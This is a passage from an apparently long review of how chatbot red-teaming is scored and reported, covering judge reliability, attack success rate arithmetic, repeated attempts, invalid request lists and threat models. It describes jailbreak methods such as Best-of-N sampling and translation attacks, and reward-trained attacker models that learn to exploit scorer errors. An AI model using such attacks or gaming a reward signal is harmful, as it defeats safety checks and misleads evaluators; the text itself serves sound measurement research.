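*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a judge based on Qwen, a family of open models. Three security researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen replies from the paper's red-teaming system. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the first on 98% of "safe" verdicts and 97% of "unsafe" ones.

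The four studies asked their judges to do different things.

| Study | Replies | Standard for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | All replies to one attack, mostly refusals | One researcher | Agreement beyond chance from 0.21 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Replies that another judge had flagged | Researchers and paid labellers | Close to chance |
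| Erez and colleagues | Categories in which two scorers often disagreed | GPT-5.2, checked by one researcher | 72% for the default scorers, 89% for Grok-4.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | A random sample from red-teaming | Three security researchers | 100% for "safe", 96% for "unsafe" |

Liang and colleagues' judge had a fairly easy task. It scored replies from 0 to 5, and anything above 0 counted as unsafe. The replies it scored as safe were all explicit refusals, so it was separating refusals from all other replies. The human labellers used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge shows that it applied the rubric as people would. People with a different idea of harm might have disagreed with both the judge and the labellers.

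A clear rubric probably helps in general. The best scorer in Wan and colleagues' test, at 0.81, was a GPT-4o judge given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only specialised safety models from 2024 or earlier as judges, so a strong current model might do better on the same replies.

A poor judge can look accurate when most of the replies in a test are plain refusals. Suppose a test has 900 plain refusals, 50 harmful replies and 50 that are borderline but harmless. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses at random on the rest will agree with people about 95% of the time. It will also flag about 25 harmful replies and 25 harmless ones, so about half of the successful attacks it reports will be false.

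Chen and colleagues defend their use of Perspective by citing Si and colleagues' finding that it matched human labels 92.9% of the time. But if only 5% of replies were toxic, a scorer that never flagged anything would match people 95% of the time. It is more informative to know how often people agree with a scorer's "toxic" verdicts and how many toxic replies it misses.

### When the scorer also trains the attacker

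A scorer's mistakes do more damage when the attacker is also trained on its scores. Suppose an attacker can write two types of message. Direct questions draw a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the scorer judges every reply to them correctly. Riddles never draw a harmful reply, but the scorer wrongly flags 30% of the replies to them. An attacker that writes half of each has a measured success rate of 25% and a real one of 10%. Training by reward will push it towards riddles, because they are rewarded more often. If it ends up writing only riddles, its measured rate will be 30% and its real rate will be zero.

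The scorer also becomes less accurate in this example, although it hasn't changed. It wrongly flags 15 out of every 90 harmless replies (17%) at the start and 30% by the end, because training has steered the attacker towards texts that the scorer misjudges. A researcher who checked the scorer on ordinary conversations, or on the attacker's early messages, would overestimate its accuracy at the end of training.

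Kwon and colleagues' attackers ended up with a real success rate of zero in this way when nothing stopped them from writing gibberish.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some further evidence from attacks that search for a good prompt without training an attacker model. One of them, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and stops when a judge flags a reply as harmful. With that many tries, a false alarm is likely even if the judge rarely makes one. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

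The researchers also checked whether replies became more harmful as an attack progressed, and found that the human ratings changed little. They take this as a sign that the attacks were exploiting the judges. But people rated only the replies that StrongREJECT flagged, so the number of harmful replies could have risen substantially while the harmful share of the flagged ones stayed the same.

Some false successes come from the test itself rather than from how a judge rates the reply. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system. They found that the attacker could earn a reward for an attack that hadn't really happened, and studied two checks to prevent this.

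When the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal information past a detector, the training program checks that the attacker's message contains that exact information and gives no reward if it doesn't. If the information is missing, the detector is right to report nothing. The check must still accept information that a reader could recognise despite unusual characters or spacing. On 800 of the attacker's messages, an earlier language-model checker wrongly reported the information as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was missing. The best of the newer checkers, a specialised model called Jev, did so in 2.5%.

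The other check is for replies that break a different rule from the one the attacker was targeting. For example, an attacker trying to extract a recipe might get someone's phone number instead. Rewarding that attack would train the attacker to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers found 274 cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted an attack as successful but its explanation suggested a different kind of failure. One of them reviewed every case by hand and confirmed none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, leaving 51 that would still have earned a reward.

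Jev was also stricter than Opus. It rejected about a third of all attacks Opus had credited, but 81% of the known false wins. That difference suggests that it could recognise at least some false wins and wasn't just rejecting more of everything.

The study also shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor goal. The researchers trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, compared with 80.3% for Jev. But a model that copies Opus closely is likely to copy Opus's false wins too, and the researchers didn't test Laya on the 274 cases. They chose those cases because they looked suspicious, so the results on them don't show how common such errors are. They also didn't test whether a better judge produces a better attacker.

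ToxicBot wasn't trained with a reward, but Chen and colleagues used Perspective both to choose its 205 openers and to measure how well they worked. If Perspective misjudged a harmless reply as toxic, the opener that drew it could get onto the list, and a similar reply in the test could then count as a success. The effect should be weaker than in training by reward, because the selection happened once rather than many thousands of times. Si and colleagues likewise used Perspective both to choose ToxicBuddy's training comments and to score its attacks, and results from their second classifier didn't confirm the benefit of prefixes on DialoGPT.

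### More reliable scoring

The easiest precaution is to measure the finished attacker with a scorer that wasn't used to build it, as NVIDIA's researchers did for their held-out goals. The test scorer should differ substantially from the training scorer, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if the reward came from a safety classifier, a general language model with a written rubric would be better than another safety classifier trained on similar data.

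Liang and colleagues only partly separated the two roles. Their judge selected which attacks to learn from, and a different model supplied the reward for retraining the chatbot. They then measured the chatbot's safety with the same kind of judge and rubric that had selected the attacks, so any harm the rubric doesn't cover could go unnoticed at both stages.

Even a separate scorer's decisions need checking against people's judgements. The labellers shouldn't know which attacker wrote a message or what the scorer decided, since either could influence them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers saw the original request and the reply, but not the attacker's altered version of the request. Wan and colleagues wrote their labelling rules after a trial run and fixed them before the main work, so they couldn't adjust the rules to suit the results. They also recommend reporting what the labellers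 know about the subject. Someone who can't program may be unable to tell whether malicious code would run.

Researchers don't have to label every reply. In Wan and colleagues' test, a person who read only the 112 replies the scorers disagreed on and the 10 they all flagged would have found at least 39 of the 48 successes by reading 12% of the replies. Labelling a random sample of the other 918 would then show whether all the scorers had missed any successes, since labelling only the flagged replies can reveal false alarms but not misses.

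Both people and automated judges should see the conversation and the attacker's goal, but give a verdict only on the target's latest reply, so that the target isn't blamed for the attacker's words. If the judge is a language model that reads the attacker's messages, however, training could reward the attacker for messages that mislead the judge. One safeguard is to score each reply with and without the conversation and have a person read the ones whose verdict changes.

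Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the replies along with the scores and the date of scoring. Later readers can then rescore the replies with a newer tool. That will be impossible for studies that reported only Perspective scores and kept no replies.

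## What an attack success rate counts

After the scorer has judged every reply, the researcher has to turn the verdicts into one percentage, and the same verdicts can give several. Suppose an attacker sends three different messages for each of four goals, with these results:

| Goal | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Success | Failure |
| B | Failure | Success | Failure |
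| C | Failure | Failure | Success |
| D | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four of the twelve attempts (33%) succeeded. The best single message, number 2, worked for two of the four goals (50%). Three of the four goals (75%) had at least one success. A paper could report any of these percentages as its attack success rate (ASR).

Published attack success rates are usually shares of *goals*, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out, although the name suggests a share of attacks, like the 33% figure. Papers also differ in what they require for a goal to count as a success. For example, one study uses "Top-1 ASR" for the 75% kind of figure, and another uses it for the 50% kind.

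### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, treat an ASR as an estimate of something and ask what that something is. Their answer starts with a *threat model*, which has three parts. The success criterion defines exactly which replies count as bad. The goal distribution describes the range of harmful requests that matter and how common each is. The conditions cover everything else, such as what the attacker can see, how many attempts it gets and how the target is set up. Together these define a true success rate:

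$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(g, Y_g) = 1\,]$$

Here $g$ is a goal drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $Y_g$ is the set of replies that the attack elicits under the stated conditions, and $s$ is the correct verdict on them. Researchers never observe $\alpha$ directly. They compute the ASR instead, using a scorer in place of $s$ and a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$.

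Two ASRs are worth comparing if the true rates behind them are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and if each ASR is a good estimate of its own true rate, which they call *measurement validity*. In their medical example, one trial reports how many patients survived for two years on a new drug, and another reports how many survived for three years on the old one. The two figures don't show which drug is better, and more patients or a confidence interval wouldn't help, because the trials measured different things.

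They found the same problem in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, both on Llama-2-13B-chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words. It generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a separate model picked the most promising one for scoring. GCG got one reply per request, after 500 steps of refining its message. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% is the share for which one particular reply did. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by scoring replies to 392 of the 500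 messages that GCG produced along the way.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% in five attempts, 39.5% in 50 and 98% in 392, even though the attack is equally effective on every attempt.

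Requests differ in difficulty, so the formula applies to each one separately. If request $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the expected rate over $n$ requests is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K$$

Two targets can have the same single-attempt rate and very different rates after several attempts. Suppose one target always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, while another complies with each request 20% of the time. Both score 20% on one attempt. After five attempts, the first still scores 20% and the second about 67%.

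Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 replies for each request at each setting. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the *temperature*, which controls how random the target's word choice is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more requests had some chance of succeeding, and even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 attempts. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable, but most of those settings made little difference for a user who asks once.

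Putting an average single-attempt rate into the formula therefore can't be expected to give the right answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own unknown success probability. Results in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the error. An attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one reply each from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The formula gives 85% for five independent attempts at 32%, but the measured rate with five replies was 66%. With only 50 requests, some of that gap could be chance, but differences in success probability between requests would also make the measured rate lower than the formula's.

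The same experiment reversed the ranking of two attacks. DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one reply per request, while a rival attack that repeatedly rewrites the request reached 64% using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The limit took away four of the rewriting attack's five searches as well as most of its replies, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The rewriting attack also still used extra model calls to write and check its messages, which a limit on the target's replies doesn't count.

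The formula fits repeated, independent attempts best. An attacker model that reads the target's refusals and adjusts its next message can do better on the fifth attempt than on the first, so its success rate may rise faster than the formula predicts.

### Asking the same thing fifty times

A jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should at least succeed more often than the plain request made 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this with 160 requests from a comparison by Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. That comparison counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the plain requests only one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, the plain requests had a reported success rate of 31%.

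With 50 replies per plain request at a temperature of 2.0, the attack success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness could therefore have come from the number of attempts.

Different scorers produced the 83% and the 88%, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and replies at that setting can become incoherent. A later test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how much these choices matter. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 plain requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. A classifier released by Huang and colleagues, the same kind of scorer that produced the 83%, gave a success rate of 80%. A language model following a written rubric gave 50%, and a search for refusal phrases gave 100%. One of the researchers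 read the replies and estimated 42%, using informal criteria.

So the 83% probably includes many false successes. Repetition still has a large effect, because all three scorers had given the same model a 0% success rate when it replied only once per request. A developer who tests each request once and sees a refusal hasn't shown that the model will refuse the next time.

### Requests that break no rule

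A list of requests can also poorly represent the goals that matter. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of Chu and colleagues' list because plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. One of those categories was adult content, where the supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model could answer without breaking the rules under any reasonable reading.

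They then compared the ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their tests. Complying with only one of the requests would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model *could* do something, such as produce campaign posts, but didn't give the details it would need to do it. In Chu and colleagues' published sample replies, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

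Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit ban. Given those ten requests, the rates mostly show that the models answered questions they were allowed to answer. Other readers might sort the seven borderline requests differently. Even a perfect scorer of compliance would still have counted answers to permitted questions as successes.

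Differences between categories of harm can also reflect how the requests were chosen. If a chatbot fails on 60% of the requests about fraud and 30% of those about weapons, the fraud requests may have been milder. The comparison would mean more if both sets came from what people actually ask the chatbot.

### Two equally safe targets that score 46% and 60%

Scorer errors can be put into a formula too. Out of all attacks, a share $\alpha$ truly succeed, and the scorer flags some fraction of those, its true positive rate (TPR). The remaining $1-\alpha$ fail, and the scorer wrongly flags some fraction of them, its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two kinds of flag gives the ASR to expect:

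$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show that a scorer can be equally accurate on two targets and still misrank them. In their example, half of the attacks on each target truly succeed and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on target A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on target B. The table shows what happens to 100 attacks on each target.

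| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that truly succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the scorer flags | 38 | 45 |
| Failures the scorer flags by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Most of the scorer's mistakes are missed successes on A and false alarms on B. If a paper reported only "80% accuracy on both models", readers couldn't tell that the 14-point gap came entirely from the scorer.

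Real scorers behave differently from one target model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of the ways Claude 2.1 refuses requests for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, so the judges disagreed about which model had the higher rate.

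Scoring errors can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was the highest of eight attacks, at 96%, when they searched replies for refusal phrases, but the lowest, at 2.7%, when they used their rubric-based judge. They read 50 of the selected replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

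If the researcher knows the scorer's error rates, the formula can run backwards:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for target A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for target B. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled.

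The correction works badly with a poor scorer, because it divides any error in the measured rate by TPR minus FPR. If that difference is 0.60, a measured rate that is 3 points too high gives a corrected rate that is 5 points too high. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the same error makes the corrected rate 30 points too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats a warning from epidemiology against using the correction indiscriminately.

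A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the scorer's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) use it. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the scorer missed. In the example, it gives 38% for A and 45% for B, which are both too low and still make the two targets look different.

### Five turns, five chances for a false alarm

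The same arithmetic applies within a conversation. One flagged reply is enough to count a conversation towards the toxic conversation rate (TSG), so five turns give the scorer five chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag

$$1-(1-0.02)^5 = 9.6\%$$

of conversations that contain no toxic reply at all. ToxicBot's best NT2T rates on the three outside chatbots were 10%, 11% and 12%. A small error rate could therefore produce something close to the study's main evidence that non-toxic messages draw toxic replies.

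The results for polite conversations are a good objection to this explanation. Chen and colleagues scored them in the same way, and Perspective flagged at most 2% of them on any chatbot. Even if every flag was a mistake, the error rate was only about 0.4% per reply. To explain ToxicBot's results, the rate would have to be at least five times higher in its more heated conversations.

The scorer's error rate would probably have to be higher still, because a flagged reply counts towards NT2T only if the message before it was non-toxic, and many of ToxicBot's messages were toxic. If three of the five turns in a typical conversation qualified, the scorer would need to be wrong on about 3.5% to 4.2% of replies to produce NT2T rates of 10% to 12%.

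Heated conversations could plausibly raise the error rate that much. Replies in them are more likely to mention race or religion, which Perspective tends to score too high, and more of the replies are likely to score near the 0.5 threshold, where a small error changes whether a reply counts as toxic. With the selected openers, the chatbots' replies scored between 0.17 and 0.34 on average, compared with 0.05 or less in the polite conversations, although the toxic replies account for part of that rise.

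NT2T can also be wrong because Perspective scores the message as well as the reply. If ToxicBot sends a toxic message that scores 0.48, just below the threshold, a toxic reply to it counts as a response to a *non-toxic* message. ToxicBot's messages averaged between 0.46 and 0.49. Polite messages almost never score that close to the threshold, so the polite conversations can hardly reveal this mistake.

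The polite conversations therefore rule out a uniform 2% error rate, but errors could still be concentrated in the conversations that matter. Perspective could also have missed toxic replies, which would make the true rates higher. Reading the 33 conversations behind the three NT2T rates would largely settle the question of false alarms.

The success rates that ToxicBot reports for TSG are harder to explain by false alarms. For false alarms alone to produce the 34% rate on BlenderBot-large, the scorer would have to wrongly flag 8% of replies. For the 67% rate on BlenderBot-small, it would have to wrongly flag about 20%. These error rates are 20 to 50 times the highest rate consistent with the polite conversations.

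The 9.6% figure assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. A repetitive chatbot might give the same misjudged reply five times in one conversation and never in the next. If all the mistakes clustered like that, a 2% error rate per reply would affect only 2% of conversations.

For this reason, anyone correcting a conversation rate needs error rates measured on conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against mixing per-reply and per-conversation rates. Suppose that 12% of conversations are flagged and that the scorer catches 90% of the conversations with a toxic reply. The corrected rate is 3% with the per-conversation false positive rate of 9.6%, but it would be 11.4% with the per-reply rate of 2%. The paper adds that a rate of zero from a scorer that misses most failures is almost no evidence of how many there were.

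### Retries and stopping at the first flag

Many newer attackers can also abandon a conversation and start again, which gives the scorer more chances to raise a false alarm. Ten conversations of five turns contain 50 replies. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of replies and its mistakes are independent, it would count 39.5% of the attacker's goals as achieved even if the target never did anything wrong. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five conversational attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and restarts. The ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their lead. Zhang, Wei and colleagues conclude that an ASR partly measures how much the attacker was allowed to search.

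An attack that stops at the first flagged reply, as Best-of-N does, can record a success when that reply isn't harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead. People judged only 22% of the flagged replies in that study to be harmful. If that rate held for every request and the flagging mistakes were independent, one flagged reply would have a 22% chance of being harmful, and five would have about a 70% chance of including at least one harmful reply. The true gain would be smaller because mistakes tend to repeat on the same request, and a person still has to read the replies to know which requests really produced a harmful one.

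### What a report must state

The papers by Chouldechova and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues both end with advice on reporting. The table combines their main points and applies them to Chen and colleagues' tests on the three outside chatbots.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | What Chen and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A share of replies, conversations or goals can differ several-fold | Share of conversations |
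| Turns | Each reply is another chance to fail, and to be misjudged | Five |
| Attempts | Retries raise the rate without improving the attack | 100 conversations per setting, with no retries described |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first flag can record a false alarm as a success | Five turns in every conversation |
| Target settings | Random word choice makes repeated attempts more productive | Beam search for BlenderBot; random sampling at temperature 0.8 for DialoGPT |
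| Scorer errors for each target | Different errors can make equally safe targets look different | One overall agreement figure, 92.9%, from an earlier study |
| Simple baseline with the same budget | It separates the attacker's skill from its number of chances | Human-written messages over five turns, but no untrained DialoGPT as the attacker |

For attacks that can retry, it isn't enough to report the success rate at a single number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, with plain requests on the same graph. The graph would show whether a target that refuses once still refuses on the fiftieth attempt, and how much the attacker improves on repeating the plain request.

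## Whether an elicited reply shows a risk to users

If a person has confirmed that the flagged replies are toxic and the researcher has calculated the success rate properly, the test has shown that the chatbot can produce such replies. Whether anyone will receive one, and what harm it would do, depends on who uses the chatbot and what they write to it.

### Ordinary users, provokers and adversaries

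The following three cases are different threat models in Chouldechova and colleagues' sense, and they call for different tests. An ordinary user asks for help with an email and gets an insult. A provoker goads the chatbot, out of curiosity or spite, until it says something vile. A determined adversary wants something specific, such as instructions for a crime, and keeps trying until the chatbot supplies it.

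| | Ordinary user | Provoker | Determined adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker model must resemble | Everyday messages, in their everyday proportions | The messages that bored, curious or angry people really send | No one in particular, but it should have no more access or attempts than a real adversary could get |
| Who suffers | The user | Often other people: those who see the reply, the group it insults, the company | The victims of whatever the adversary does with the reply |
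| What would show the risk | The rate of toxic replies in real or replayed conversations | The rate of toxic replies to real provocations, and how common provocations are | One success that others can reproduce, and a check that the content would really help |

Tay's attackers provoked it, and its followers saw the results. ToxicBot's non-toxic messages are closer to ordinary use, but the polite conversations in the same study are closer still. These drew toxic replies at most 2% of the time.

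Red-teaming research has focused on the adversary. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them treated the work as a search for prompts that succeed, and 19 worked only on single messages. The researchers argue that focusing on malicious actors draws attention away from everyday harms and from who uses the system and for what. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so company practice may differ.

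### From a success rate to cases per million

An attacker's success rate is conditional. It estimates how often the chatbot fails *when someone writes as the attacker does*, and contains no information about how often anyone does. If $m$ is the share of conversations in which the user writes like the attacker, $f$ is the failure rate in those conversations and $b$ is the failure rate in all others, then the overall rate is

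$$P(\text{toxic reply}) = m f + (1-m)\,b$$

A red-teaming study measures something like $f$. The example below adds invented values for the rest:

- **Assumption 1:** $f$ is 40%, the attacker's measured success rate, and real provokers do exactly as well.
- **Assumption 2:** $b$ is 0.01%, or one ordinary conversation in 10,000.
- **Assumption 3:** no filter stands between the chatbot and the user.
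- **Assumption 4:** $m$ is 0.01%, 0.5% or 5%.

| Share of users who write like the attacker | Cases from those users | Cases from everyone else | Total per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | about 100 | about 2,100 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 95 | 20,095 |

The same 40% success rate can occur with 140 toxic conversations per million or with 20,000. In the top row, most of the toxic cases come from ordinary conversations, which the attacker never tested.

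Some evidence supports the 5%. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. In 110,229 of them (5.0%), a classifier scored the user's side as toxic, and in a third of those it scored the chatbot's side as toxic too. But the collections include conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. Also, a user who swears at a chatbot isn't necessarily writing like a trained attacker.

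Assumption 1 is also doubtful, because the attackers are trained to succeed. If real users who try to provoke the chatbot succeeded only 10% of the time, the figure in the bottom row would fall from 20,095 cases to 5,095.

### How realistic simulated users are

Most studies of how realistic simulated users are have used cooperative ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real conversations, extracted the user's task from each, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. They compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and errors.

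Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, wrote 418, and GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. The simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more and reveal more about themselves. Liu and colleagues warn that such easy conversation partners make a chatbot look better than it is. Tests with simulated users could also miss unprovoked toxicity if chatbots are more likely to produce it with users who are curt, confused or annoyed.

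UserLM, the model trained on real ChatGPT conversations, was closer to real users on most measures. Matching the real mix of feedback would require changing 6.7% of its feedback labels, compared with 45.4% for GPT-4o-mini with the simple instruction. UserLM had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the collection it was trained on. It also erred in the other direction on length, at 90 words per conversation.

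A trained classifier can tell simulated users from real ones almost perfectly. For *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers collected 4,146 conversations between paid participants and a shopping assistant, and generated 3,549 more with three kinds of simulated shopper. Their classifier was 99% accurate on conversations it hadn't seen. A much simpler one that used only single words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most simulated shoppers. A language model with no training for the task was 57% accurate.

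*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with human readers. Its simulator gives each user a personality, flaws and a hidden background to reveal gradually. Annotators judged 75% of real sessions and 72% of simulated ones to be human, and their overall accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance. These percentages are consistent with two annotators each reading 16 real and 16 simulated sessions and getting 33 of the 64 answers right. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 63%.

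The two results may not conflict. *ConvApparel*'s untrained judge did little better than *PersonaForge*'s annotators, and only a classifier trained on thousands of examples could separate the two groups reliably. Lv and colleagues also matched the number of turns and standardised the formatting, which removed some clues. Training a classifier on *PersonaForge* conversations would show whether they are more realistic or whether people can't see the difference.

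For red-teaming, it matters more whether the target reacts to a simulated user as it would to a real one. Lv and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of simulator affects how the target reacts. On their benchmark of work tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.2% when another copy played the user and 79.7% when GPT-5.5 did, though the ranking of the systems they compared stayed the same. An attacker model might likewise rank chatbots correctly while poorly estimating how often each one fails.

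### From cooperative users to hostile ones

None of these three studies tested hostile users, so their percentages can't show how closely an attacker model resembles a real person trying to provoke a chatbot. Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, Meshi and colleagues paid people to shop, and Lv and colleagues studied people at work.

Some of the findings probably apply to attacker models too. Instructions alone are unlikely to give an attacker a real provoker's vocabulary or message length, and training on real hostile conversations should help. Meshi and colleagues also found that training on real conversations helped simulated shoppers react to an unfamiliar situation. Simulators trained only on conversations with a good shopping assistant still expressed more frustration with a deliberately bad one, much as people did, while a simulator that relied on instructions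 adapted less well.

Cooperative simulators test a chatbot too gently, but a reward-trained attacker may not err in the same direction. It is probably a harder test than real provokers in some ways, because it keeps going when a person would get bored or give up. It may be an easier test in other ways, since real provokers use new slang, share tricks with each other and try far more kinds of message than a trained attacker that has narrowed to a few. A direct test would take recorded hostile conversations, give the attacker the same openers and aims against the same chatbot, and compare how often the chatbot gives toxic replies in each set.

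### What people have really sent

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) documents this behaviour using 609 conversations with the Luda chatbot that users had posted as screenshots on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. Annotators sorted the conversations by the user's apparent purpose.

| Purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat, no test | 300 | 49% |
| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
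| Asking about social issues to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| "Taming" the bot, often sexually | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Trying to extract personal information | 20 | 3% |

About half the users were testing Luda in some way, but few of them resembled an attacker trained to draw insults. An attacker that never tried taming would miss something Luda's users did. The shares can't be used to estimate $m$, because people post the conversations they find worth showing, and nobody knows how many they didn't post.

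Developers have complete logs and could count provocations, but they would need a reliable way to recognise them. When Choi and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify each user's purpose, it was right 38% of the time, whereas answering "no test" every time would have been right 49% of the time. GPT-4 labelled many casual conversations as tests, so a count of provokers based on its labels would have been far too high. A current model might do much better, but people would still need to check a sample of its labels.

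Creo and colleagues used their 2.2 million conversations to test whether real jailbreaks are more sophisticated than normal conversations. They found almost no difference on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, even in communities that try to break chatbots. This suggests that elaborate machine-written attacks are unlike what most people send.

Their definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. A conversation counts as an attempt only if the user's side scores as toxic, so a politely worded trick goes into the "normal" group. So does a toxic reply to a harmless message, which is what ToxicBuddy and ToxicBot were built to find. The 2.1 million "normal" conversations therefore include an unknown number in which ordinary users received toxic replies. Sorting these conversations into Si and colleagues' four groups would give an estimate of $b$, at least for chatbots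 of that period.

The conditional failure rate can also change while users behave much the same. In WildChat, replies became less toxic in June 2023, but the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. Creo and colleagues attribute the improvement to an update of the underlying models.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reports of public incidents and found 68 harmful conversations with enough of the text on record. It attributed 76% of these incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. False information was the most common hazard, occurring in more than a third of them. However, journalists and social media users choose what to publicise, companies keep some failures private, and adversaries who succeed have no reason to report it. The researchers advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

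### The case for unrealistic attacks

A single reproducible failure refutes a claim that a chatbot never gives a certain kind of reply. The developer can start fixing the fault without knowing how common it is. The realism of the attack prompts matters least for determined adversaries, who can train or download their own attacker model.

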